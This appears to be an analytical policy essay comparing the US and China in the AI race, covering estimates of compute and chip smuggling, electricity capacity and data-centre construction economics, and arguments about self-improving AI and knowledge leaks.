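The analysis so far assumes that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies. Proponents such as Leopold Aschenbrenner think it will not, because AI can do the research that improves AI. If they are right, the history of technological leads fading within a generation may be a poor guide to AI, and a decisive strategic advantage becomes possible.

Suppose two countries develop AI along the same path, one a year behind the other. If the capability of their systems doubles every year, the leader's are always twice as capable. If automated research shortens the doubling time to three months, the same one-year delay makes the leader's systems sixteen times as capable, and a three-year delay makes them about four thousand times as capable. The follower may work just as hard and never catch up. By this reasoning, a lead of one to three years could matter as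 much as the decades-long technological gap between the two armies in the Gulf War.

On this view, data centres matter because automated scientists would run in them, a reason that neither Thompson nor Ding considered. A country with twice the compute could run twice as many when their number mattered most.

The conclusion depends on growth staying exponential. If progress slows until each year adds the same amount, a lead of ten units to nine later becomes twenty to nineteen, and the relative advantage shrinks towards zero. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), a May article by two American law professors, argues that such a slowdown is likely. Diminishing returns are normal in technology, and scaling laws show that equal improvements require ever larger amounts of compute. Arbel and Tokson expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to ultimately limit self-improving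 AI, and a rival with more of these to catch up.

They are right that self-improvement does not guarantee a permanent lead, but the scaling laws they cite describe what more compute does for a model trained by a given method, not how fast automated researchers would find better methods. And if factories and electricity are the final limits, building them matters more to the outcome. The objection to Aschenbrenner's argument for a runaway lead therefore also supports OpenAI's argument for building power plants, and China may be better placed to benefit.

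### Finish lines and leaks

Arbel and Tokson object to the idea of winning because military competition in AI, unlike the race to the Moon, has no end point. Each side can keep adding capabilities. To turn a temporary lead into a lasting victory, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research and monitor it indefinitely, or threaten it with annihilation until it submitted. They think politicians who mean this by "winning" should say so. They also doubt that it would work, since many Chinese nuclear systems are not on networks an AI could easily attack.

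The American nuclear monopoly is the closest historical test. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had a weapon that could destroy cities, and it did not use the threat to stop the Soviet programme. Soviet spies stole much of the design. The decisive advantage in weapons lasted four years and changed less than one might have expected. Proponents can reply that the early American arsenal was small and that a superintelligent system would offer many options short of mass killing. Arbel and Tokson accept that the advantages of superintelligence could be enormous. They then shift from arguing that the advantage is small to arguing that seizing it before anyone can control such systems would be reckless, which depends on evidence about safety.

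Their other main argument is that knowledge leaks, so a leader that speeds up also speeds up its competitors. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. The Chinese company DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's freely available Llama, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's methods. Anthropic has documented three Chinese firms using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its models through more than 16 million exchanges.

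Competitors can benefit from an innovation without copying it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by working through a problem at length before replying. The company disclosed little about how it had done this, but competitors knew that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek released R1, which used it successfully. Arbel and Tokson argue that the American lead had rested mostly on chips, data and capital before o1, and that the contest afterwards depended more on algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate for themselves.

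Leaks of this kind limit how long a lead in models can last, but a follower that copies quickly can still always be a few months behind, as the measured gap between American and Chinese models suggests. Whether a few months matter depends on the speed of progress, so the dispute again depends on self-improvement. A country also needs more than ideas. Learning how o1 worked did not give DeepSeek the chips to serve such a model to hundreds of millions of people.

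Arbel and Tokson expect AI models to become commercially interchangeable. Users switch when another model is cheaper, faster or more reliable, and the laboratories trade places at the top of the rankings from month to month. This weakens the case that early market share will lock in influence abroad. Owners of data centres are less exposed because interchangeable models still have to run somewhere, so a country could lose its lead in models and still earn income from its data centres. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that there are good arguments on both sides and that firms may yet find lasting ways to stand out.

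They also name stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on advanced chips, as technologies that did not leak. Leads in both have lasted for decades because they depend on large investments, specialised factories and skills that engineers learn by practice and cannot easily write down. AI research, by contrast, spreads through papers, public access to models and the hiring of rivals' staff.

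The second exception matters a great deal because the best AI chips depend on that lithography. Arbel and Tokson say that policymakers may be right to seek a durable lead through chip design, lithography, large data centres and power generation, but they reject using a race to excuse AI companies from ordinary regulation. Their case is therefore compatible with much of what Anthropic asks for on chips. It also suggests that some parts of the infrastructure are more secure than others. Lithography machines are very hard to copy and data centre buildings are easy to copy, so a country that has the buildings but must import the chips holds the less secure part. The United States does not hold the secure part alone either, because the machines come from ASML, a Dutch company, and the most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan's TSMC.

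### Data centres as a means of diffusion

Ding's theory seems to imply that governments should worry less about data centres and more about training people. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give proponents a good reply, which is that a firm cannot adopt AI without the compute to run it. They expect companies with fast access to plenty of compute to adopt AI sooner in drug discovery, logistics and software. On this view, a data centre is more like a power line than a chemical laboratory. If demand for compute exceeds supply, prices rise, and hospitals and small manufacturers are among the first to go without.

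The reply shows that the world needs data centres for AI to spread, but not that each country needs its own. A cotton mill needed its steam engine on the premises, but an accountant in Lisbon can use a model running in Texas without noticeable delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues answer that a foreign supplier can raise prices, ration access or cut it off in a crisis. That is a serious concern for an army, and for a country whose hospitals depend on the service. For most businesses in ordinary times, though, foreign compute will spread AI about as well as domestic compute.

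Wei and Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers, so that its own multiplication drives its spread. This would alter Ding's theory more deeply. In Ding's history, the scarce resource was always people, the mechanics and programmers who adapted a general invention to a particular workshop or office. If AI systems can do much of this work themselves, a country short of engineers could rent the skill from a data centre, and compute would take over part of the role that Ding gives to schools. Managers would still have to reorganise the work, and regulators would have to allow it. In its plan, the White House attributed what it saw as slow adoption to distrust, complicated rules and a lack of clear standards, and more data centres would not fix these problems.

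## Counts of chips, data centres and power plants

Physical counts are the most direct test of two links in the argument, from electricity to compute and from compute to AI capability. At first sight both links fail. China generates 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States but has only about a seventh as much AI compute. Despite that gap, the two countries' best models are only months apart.

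### How researchers count chips

No public register lists the world's AI chips, so researchers have to infer how many there are and who has them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that produces many of the published estimates, counts chips in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's peak. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

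H100-equivalents measure a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed. They leave out software and memory, which often limits how fast a chip can answer users. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the example of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at serving users. The unit probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips, because Huawei's less mature software gets less out of the hardware.

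Chip sales figures are one of three kinds of evidence researchers use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* draws them from chip companies' earnings reports and disclosures, and from outside analysts. They show who bought the chips but not always where the chips went. Nvidia may also record a sale when it delivers to a company that assembles servers, weeks or months before anyone switches the chips on.

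Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines customs records, which show which country the hardware entered, with estimates of domestic production. It reports that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made there. This roughly seven-to-one ratio is based only on where the chips are located. A chip in Virginia counts as American even if a Chinese company rents it, and a chip in Malaysia counts for neither country.

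Satellite images let analysts check individual sites, because the cooling equipment on a roof indicates how much power the computers below can use. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that its figures for this quantity, called IT power, are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. When analysts know the number and type of chips, they multiply the number by the power each chip draws, which is more reliable. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the first working building at Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, to June 2025, partly because streaks of colour around the cooling-tower fans showed that the fans were turning.

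Chinese sites are harder to find and verify, so the Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's data, treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds.

### Why estimates of China's share differ

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, half the share in the customs data. ChinaTalk's estimate is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14 per cent of a world total of roughly 20 million. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what each count includes.

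| Source of compute | ChinaTalk's estimate, in H100-equivalents | Included in Epoch's ownership figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | Yes |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | Huawei's only, about 700,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | No |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | No |

Legally purchased chips and Huawei's chips add up to 1.16 million, or nearly 6 per cent of the world total, which is close to Epoch's ownership figure. Smuggled chips and those of smaller Chinese makers, such as Alibaba and Baidu, bring the amount inside China to about 1.8 million, or 9 per cent, which is close to the customs figure. Rented compute accounts for the rest.

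The match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because ChinaTalk took many of its sales figures from Epoch. But a second ChinaTalk writer, Nick Corvino, separately reached nearly the same total by estimating how much compute China's models would need. ChinaTalk still considers the number accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

Even allowing for all of this, the United States leads. If 72 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents are in the United States, it has about 14.4 million. The top of ChinaTalk's range for China is 4.8 million, a third as many.

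### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90 per cent confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The researchers estimated the flow of smuggled chips to China in two ways. First, they added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases dominate the list. Employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, allegedly diverted $2.5 billion of equipment, and tens of thousands of chips appear to be missing from the Malaysian data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. The researchers reduced this total to allow for possible errors in the allegations, then scaled it up on the assumption that journalists and police detect about a quarter of all smuggling. This gave a median estimate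 of 530,000. Second, they multiplied the number of dealers in China by the chips each might sell in a year, which gave a median of 700,000.

The estimates depend most on the assumed detection rate, for which there is little evidence. The researchers based it partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and they allow for anything between 10 and 80 per cent. One large case can also change the estimates a lot. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro news. Trade records give some independent support. Epoch found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

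Without smuggling, China would have had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents on its soil, and the American lead would have been about twelve to one. Including smuggled chips reduces the lead to about eight to one under the median estimate and about five to one under the highest. Smuggling therefore matters a great deal to Chinese laboratories but changes the balance between the countries only modestly. The median estimate of all compute smuggled through 2025 is smaller than the compute at a single American site, Colossus 2 in Memphis.

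### Huawei's output and Nvidia's

China would not need to smuggle or rent chips if it could make enough itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also about seven times as powerful on average, so Huawei's output would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, and no more than 6 per cent at the extremes of the estimate most favourable to Huawei. Other Chinese makers would add to this, but by ChinaTalk's count they account for less than a quarter of the computing power from Chinese-made chips.

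Memory now limits Huawei's production more than anything else. The best AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips and placing them beside the processor to supply data as fast as it can use it. Chinese factories make little of this memory. Epoch expects Huawei to exhaust its stockpile of Samsung memory this year, and half of Huawei's 2026 chips probably use a slower kind. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times what Chinese factories will supply that year, it would reach only about 11 per cent.

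These figures are a problem for Aschenbrenner's view that chips matter less than power because China can make usable ones at two or three times the cost. He was roughly right about the cost. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's best chip does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's, though Huawei's may match it in memory speed per dollar. But there are not yet enough Chinese chips for China to make up the difference by spending more.

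Huawei partly compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's equivalent. This approach uses more electricity for the same work, and China's power plants could help supply it.

### From capacity to average output

China added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024. OpenAI was right that this equals about a third of American capacity, which is 1,251 gigawatts. An incorrect version of this claim, that China added more than the whole American grid in one year, has appeared in print.

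According to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk as Key to* (2026), a Bloomberg story, China has added more power capacity since 2021 than the United States has in total. The comparison holds only over several years, because the 543 gigawatts China added in 2025 equal 43 per cent of the American total. IEEE ComSoc's *China vs U.S* and Switchgear Magazine both wrongly assign the 543 gigawatts to 2024, although the magazine gets the comparison over several years right.

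China's National Energy Administration reported 3,890 gigawatts of generating capacity at the end of 2025, up 16.1 per cent in a year, according to CGTN (2026). By the end of October 2026 the total was 4,160 gigawatts, including 1,330 of solar and 710 of wind, and annual growth had slowed to 10.9 per cent, the business news service Yicai reports in *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). American companies added 53 gigawatts in 2025 and planned to add a record 86 in 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Batteries, which store electricity but do not generate it, make up 28 per cent of the planned American additions.

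Data centres run day and night, so average output is a better guide than capacity to how many of them a grid could supply:

average output in gigawatts = gigawatt-hours generated in a year ÷ 8,760 hours

*China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025. That is an average of about 1,210 gigawatts, less than a third of the country's generating capacity. Wind and solar made up 47.3 per cent of capacity but 22 per cent of output, according to China's State Council. Allowing for plants that opened during the year, wind and solar ran at about 16 per cent of capacity on average, and all other sources at about 47 per cent.

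The same rates give a rough estimate of the average output from the 429 gigawatts China added in 2024. Solar farms made up 277 of them, according to EIA's *China’s solar capacity installations grew rapidly in 2024*, and would deliver about 45 gigawatts on average. The other 152 would deliver about 25 if they were all wind and about 70 if none were. Together, the additions would deliver between 70 and 115 gigawatts on average, roughly a fifth of their capacity.

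Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the power capacity of all the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The power plants China builds in a year could still run all of them at full load at least twice over.

Users other than data centres take much of China's new electricity supply. The country's electricity consumption rose by more than 550 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, or an average of about 63 gigawatts. S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026) gives growth of 5 per cent for 2025, which implies a further rise of about 56 gigawatts.

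But China also has a lot of spare power capacity. In *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025), David Fishman, a consultant who follows China's power sector, says the country has always had at least 80 to 100 per cent more capacity than it needs, while American regional grids typically keep a margin of 15 per cent. He says China could run idle coal plants if renewables could not keep up with AI. Goldman Sachs analysts, cited by Energy Connects, expect China's spare capacity in 2030 to be more than three times the world's data centre demand.

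Some of that margin may be solar capacity that is useless after dark. Even after discounting generously for this, proponents are right to call electricity a Chinese strength. But the surplus is growing while compute remains scarce. In the first ten months of 2026, Chinese power plants ran for the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full capacity, or 33 per cent of the time, 214 hours fewer than in the same months of 2025. Yicai also reports that generation by China's larger power producers rose only 1.8 per cent over those months. China is building power plants much faster than it is finding uses for their electricity, and demand from AI has not made up the difference.

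Total electricity use by data centres isn't a good measure of AI capacity either. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, puts the consumption of China's computing centres at 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 and that of American data centres at 192 billion in 2024. The two countries look nearly equal because these totals include the ordinary servers that run websites, payments and video, as well as AI chips.

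### Horinger and Colossus 2

Comparing two sites shows how far electricity can substitute for better chips. Huawei's Horinger site uses Chinese chips, while Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes a site that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI filled with recent Nvidia chips. Epoch's *Colossus 1* covers an older neighbouring site with a mix of Nvidia chip generations. The ratios in this table follow from Epoch's estimates of compute, power and cost.

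| | Horinger | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 | Nvidia B200 and B300 |
| Compute, in H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 276,000 | 1,112,000 |
| IT power | 170 MW | 340 MW | 946 MW |
| Compute per megawatt | 476 | 812 | 1,175 |
| Capital cost per H100-equivalent | $79,000 | $47,000 | $32,000 |

Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much compute from each megawatt as Horinger. The specifications of individual chips show a similar gap. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists Nvidia's B200 as performing about twice as many operations per unit of energy as Huawei's 910C and 2.4 times as many as the older 910B. The site estimates are less certain than the chip specifications. A different Epoch AI page puts Colossus 2's power draw at 1,246 megawatts, which would reduce its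 advantage per megawatt to 1.9 times if its compute were unchanged.

China can easily make up for a disadvantage of this size in electricity. Huawei would need about 2.3 gigawatts instead of 0.95 to match Colossus 2 with Horinger's chips. At their 2024 pace, Chinese companies add enough power plants to supply the extra 1.4 gigawatts about every week. The two power bills would be the same if electricity in Inner Mongolia cost 40 per cent of the price in Memphis.

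Cheap electricity lowers the cost of running chips but does not increase the number available. Matching Colossus 2 would take almost fourteen times the compute at Horinger, and Huawei's entire output for 2026 would fall short by a fifth. Running at Horinger's efficiency, all of that output would draw under two gigawatts, or about 0.15 per cent of what China generates.

The same calculation gives a different result for the United States and its allies. At Colossus 2's efficiency, Nvidia's 2026 output would need about 20 gigawatts, although its newest chips should need less for the same work. Most of Nvidia's chips go to the United States, which added 53 gigawatts of capacity in 2025. That capacity has to serve every purpose, and solar farms deliver only a fraction of theirs on average, so a power shortage could well leave American chips idle. The counts therefore support the Carnegie paper's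 claim that electricity limits compute in countries that can buy chips freely, but give almost no support to the idea that it limits compute in China.

Horinger took 20 months to go from cleared land to its first working building. Colossus 2 took less than eight months to reach 278,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times what Horinger has now. The comparison is not quite fair, because the American company had an existing building next door and installed gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, and two sites cannot establish a national pattern. Still, authoritarian government evidently does not guarantee that a data centre will be built faster. Epoch also notes that companies occupy only about 76 per cent of the racks in the Horinger area. Racks would be left empty if buildings were easier to get than chips, but also if demand were weak.

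### A sevenfold lead and a gap of months

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as the leader in energy, the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in chips and cloud computing, and the two sides as equal in AI models. The rating for models is a little generous to China. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest model whose weights anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put Chinese companies about six months behind, as Energy Connects reported in February. The gap with models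 that laboratories have not released is probably larger.

A gap of three to seven months seems far too small if capability depends on compute and one side has seven times as much. Before looking for an explanation, it helps to work out what gap one should expect. Suppose that compute grows at the same rate in both countries and that new methods spread quickly between them. The follower then reaches the leader's present position after a delay of

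delay in years = log(ratio of compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

The world's stock of AI compute will at least double in 2026, because Nvidia's production for the year exceeds the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at its start. If the stock doubles every year, a seven-to-one lead puts the follower 2.8 years behind. But better methods also let developers do more with the same chips, and Aschenbrenner credited them with at least half of AI progress. If they contribute as much as new chips do, effective compute quadruples every year and the delay falls to about 17 months. Including the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad reduces the lead to about five to one and the delay to 14 months. At the top of ChinaTalk's range, the lead is three to one and the delay would be less than ten months.

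So a large lead in compute should produce only a modest lead in time when everything is growing this fast. The measured gap is even smaller, probably by half a year to a year, and there are several competing explanations for the difference.

Anthropic stresses distillation. A leading laboratory spends heavily on trial and error to find out which kinds of answers and reasoning work, and a follower that trains on the leading model's answers avoids much of that expense. This would keep the follower close behind without letting it pass, which fits Hassabis's observation that Chinese companies have not yet innovated beyond the frontier. But distillation cannot be the whole explanation. Even at a thousand words each, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic documented come to only 16 billion words, while developers train their models on trillions. Undetected distillation would add to the total,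 but a Chinese laboratory still needs a capable model of its own before it can learn much from a better one, and building that model takes compute.

Chinese developers may also use their chips more efficiently, because they have had more reason to learn how. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely available models, describes growing use of models that need less compute. It also says that Chinese chips have started to serve popular models and even to train some. The weakness of this explanation is that Chinese companies often publish their models and methods, so American competitors can adopt a good idea within months and run it on more hardware. Greater efficiency therefore narrows the gap only until American companies copy the methods behind it.

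National totals may be the wrong thing to compare. According to Epoch AI, most of the world's AI compute does not go to the laboratories that build the leading models. Google and Meta use a great deal of it to choose which posts and advertisements to show. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of the world's total, and had to divide them between training, research and serving hundreds of millions of users. A Chinese company with fewer users can devote a larger share to training. But OpenAI alone has about as much compute as there is inside China, where, as Blablová and Rahman note, dozens of developers share the supply. Without figures for individual Chinese laboratories, it is hard to tell whether their disadvantage is smaller or larger than seven to one.

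Smuggled and rented chips are already in the totals, but they probably affect model quality out of proportion to their number. Blablová and Rahman found that developers trained more than 90 per cent of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. Many Chinese teams keep their scarce Nvidia chips for training and use Huawei's to serve users, so the best smuggled and rented chips are available for the training that determines benchmark scores. ChinaTalk makes a fair point that Nvidia will not service smuggled clusters. It also argues that delays in sending data over long distances may prevent Chinese companies from training large models on chips rented in South-East Asia, but this is less convincing. During training, chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, so it makes little difference if an engineer's command takes a fraction of a second to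 arrive from Beijing. Rules against sending Chinese users' data abroad are a more likely obstacle.

The last explanation is that benchmarks miss much of what compute provides. A benchmark measures how well a model answers a set of questions, which takes only enough chips to run one copy, and doesn't measure how many people the company can serve. According to Epoch, China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. That gap is much closer in size to the gap in compute than to the gap of a few months on benchmarks. Revenue understates Chinese use, since Chinese companies charge less and give many models away. But there are also signs that compute is scarce in China. Li reports that a new cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips in Zhengzhou could meet 5 to 10 per cent of the country's demand for AI-generated text if it did nothing else.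 By that estimate, meeting all of the demand would take one to two million such chips, roughly as many as Huawei will make this year.

The evidence supports the claim that AI capability depends on compute, if capability means the amount of AI a country can use. The quality of a country's best model depends much less on compute. A Chinese company can therefore sell a good chatbot, or an intelligence agency run a few copies of a strong model, with fewer chips than a rival has. But proponents describe futures in which millions of automated researchers or workers run at once. In those futures, a country with seven times as many chips as a rival could run far more of them, even if both had equally good models.

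The calculation of delays can also be used to test whether compute affects how good models are. Huawei's output is under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and Chinese companies' share of the world's compute has been falling, so the American lead should grow unless China gains access to many more foreign chips. With effective compute growing fourfold a year, each doubling of the lead should add six months to the gap between models. If the lead doubles and Chinese models are still only three months behind, the claim that better models depend on more compute will need serious revision.

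## Financial models of speed and electricity prices

A company deciding where to run its chips cares about what electricity costs and when it will arrive, whereas politicians who want more power plants usually talk about how much electricity a country has. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model for the Carnegie Endowment that compares the effects of price and delay. They found that waiting for power generally costs a company more than paying a high price for it.

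### A 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries

The researchers modelled the same 100-megawatt data centre, full of Nvidia GB200 chips, in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each country they estimated construction time, taxes, and the costs of chips, building work, cooling, electricity and staff. They compared these with twelve years of income from renting out the chips, which the owner replaces every four years. They also included the value of the business after twelve years, which they set at eight times its average annual operating earnings.

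Money that arrives later is worth less because the owner can't invest it in the meantime, so the model discounts future income and costs by about 6 per cent a year, after inflation. These discounted amounts add up to the site's life cycle value, which is roughly $10 billion in the United States. The researchers reached this figure by averaging two cases. In the first, the owner waits for a grid connection, and in the second, the owner starts on gas generators and connects later.

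| Change to the American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20 per cent tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60 per cent of it | $172 million |
| Electricity price rises by a quarter | $110 million |

### Why a year costs more than expensive electricity

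A reader can roughly reproduce the main result. After cooling and other equipment have taken their share of the power, the site has room for about 39,000 chips at two kilowatts each. The model assumes that customers pay $10 an hour per chip and that the chips are busy 70 per cent of the time:

39,000 chips × $10 × 0.70 × 730 hours = about $200 million a month

Electricity costs 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in the model, so running the whole site around the clock costs:

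100,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.075 = about $66 million a year

That is $5.5 million a month, which the site at first earns in less than a day. If the price doubles, the owner pays an extra $66 million a year. Discounted at 6 per cent, twelve of these annual payments are worth about $550 million today. The model's figure of $441 million is lower partly because the bills start only when the site opens and because the owner can deduct them from taxable profit.

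A delay affects the whole $10 billion. If everything happens a year later, the loss is:

$10 billion × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.06) = about $566 million

This is close to the model's $543 million, so discounting explains nearly all of the cost of delay. The owner still gets twelve years of income, but both the income and the chip purchase come a year later. If the chips had already arrived and sat in a warehouse for the year, the owner would lose the chips' best-earning months, and the cost could approach $2 billion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say chips usually arrive at the end of construction today, but that longer contracts with chip designers could make idle chips more common.

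The result also depends heavily on revenue. The cost of a delay depends on the value of the whole business, while the cost of expensive electricity depends only on the electricity bill. In the model, 5 per cent more revenue raises the site's value by about 8.5 per cent. If the same ratio holds for losses, a 12 per cent fall in revenue would reduce the value to about $8 billion, and a year's delay would cost no more than a doubling of the electricity price. Chip rents could easily differ from the assumption by that much. The lowest on-demand price the researchers found in May 2026 was $10.50 an hour, but large customers get discounts, and rents fall as newer chips appear.

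Even so, speed probably matters more than electricity prices in practice, because year-long delays are common and electricity prices rarely double. A more typical price increase of 25% costs less than a three-month delay.

Other estimates of the value of speed vary widely. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put an AI cloud's revenue at $10 million to $12 million per megawatt a year. That is about half of Carnegie's starting figure, though the two may be closer over a chip's life because rents decline in Carnegie's estimate. Liu (2026), in *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈*, a story for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that each quarter's delay costs a one-gigawatt site about $10 billion in revenue. Carnegie's loss for the same delay, scaled up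 to a gigawatt, is $1.8 billion. Huang's company sells the chips, and his figure counts postponed revenue as lost.

*EFLOPS >> MWs* (2025), by the consulting firm Charles River Associates (CRA), estimates that a large cloud company would pay almost 25 per cent more for energy to open a data centre a year sooner, whereas Carnegie's model implies that it would pay more than double. CRA assumed that a data centre costs $12 million per megawatt to build, about a third of what Epoch AI's estimates imply for Colossus 2. A cheaper data centre gains less from opening early, so CRA's estimate is lower.

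### How a year's delay changes the ranking

The UAE has the shortest time to power of the ten countries, about 22 months. The United States takes 24 months, and most of the others take two to three years. The United Kingdom takes 34 months, South Korea 40 and Germany 42. The UAE also ranks first for value, 3.5 per cent ahead of the United States. Getting power nine months sooner would put the United States first, while a one-year delay would drop it from second to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

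The American site falls in the ranking even though a one-year delay reduces its value by only about 5.5 per cent, so the countries ranked second to fifth must be within 5.5 per cent of one another. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, a separate cost comparison that leaves out differences in grid connection times, found that total costs in the UAE and the United States were similar and that American energy was cheaper. The UAE's lead is also fragile, since the country falls to sixth in Carnegie's scenario of a prolonged war with Iran, which includes a year's delay and expensive insurance.

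Differences in revenue could easily outweigh differences in speed and electricity prices. The model assumes that a chip earns the same everywhere. The researchers checked cloud prices for an older generation of chips and found that most countries were within a 10 per cent band, but South Korea was 23 per cent higher. In the model, 10 per cent more revenue is worth about three years of speed, so South Korea's higher prices would probably lift it from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. The ranking is therefore better evidence about costs and delays than about where a company would earn most.

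The construction times are also rough estimates. For the United States, the researchers averaged 20 projects tracked by Epoch AI and found 13 months for sites relying on their own power and 25 months for sites relying on the grid. They raised these to 18 and 30 months because queues are lengthening and the sample favours fast projects. For India's grid, they relied mainly on two projects by one company. None of the figures includes the time needed to find a site and get early permits. The researchers used mostly public data because companies keep much of the relevant information private.

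The model's largest omission is China, so we can't use it to judge whether democracies build faster than their main rival. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) says that construction permits typically take three to six months in China and often take years in the United States. Putting China's permit times into the model would not fix the gap, because a Chinese owner could not fill the building with GB200 chips and the rest of the model would not apply.

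The model also measures a company's loss from a delay, which may be much smaller than a country's. A site that opens a year late is still worth more than $9 billion, so its owner will almost certainly build it. But when the world's stock of compute doubles every year, a country whose projects all run a year late has only about half the compute it would have had on time. That loss of compute is a stronger reason for governments to care about speed than the 5.5 per cent.

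### What holds up American projects

An American data centre may have to wait in one queue for its own grid connection while the power plants that would supply it wait in another. According to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026), the grid operator simulates the network at peak demand with the new project attached, identifies the equipment that would overload, and quotes the developer a price for upgrading it. If the developer accepts, the operator works out the physical connection and gives a second quote. The utility starts building only after the two sides sign an agreement.

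Requests to connect to the grid cost little and operators take them in order of arrival, so developers submit many for projects they may never build, sometimes for the same project in several places. Pandey and colleagues report that in mid-2024 a single Ohio utility had 35 gigawatts of requests from large users, 68 per cent of them from developers who controlled no land for the project. When a developer withdraws, the operator may have to redo the studies for everyone behind it in the queue. The median wait for a new power plant rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. CSIS reports that data centres wait up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market.

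Projects that get through the queue then need equipment such as transformers, which convert the high voltages used to carry power over long distances into voltages that customers can use. Large transformers are made to order. Before the pandemic, buyers in North America waited one year for them on average, and they now wait more than two. The United States also builds fewer power lines, about 700 miles a year between 2017 and 2021, down from 2,000 miles a year between 2012 and 2016. According to Anthropic, new transmission projects have taken more than ten years on average since 2005.

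Gas turbines are scarce because manufacturers are wary of expanding after earlier busts. GE shipped more than 60 gigawatts of turbines in 2001, during the dot-com boom, and then orders collapsed. Its successor, GE Vernova, is sold out through 2028, yet it plans to make only 24 gigawatts a year, roughly its annual output from 2007 to 2016. Four Western companies make most of the blades. China has placed export controls on yttrium, one of the metals they use, and supplies many transformer parts, so how fast the United States can build depends partly on its rival.

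### Ways round the grid

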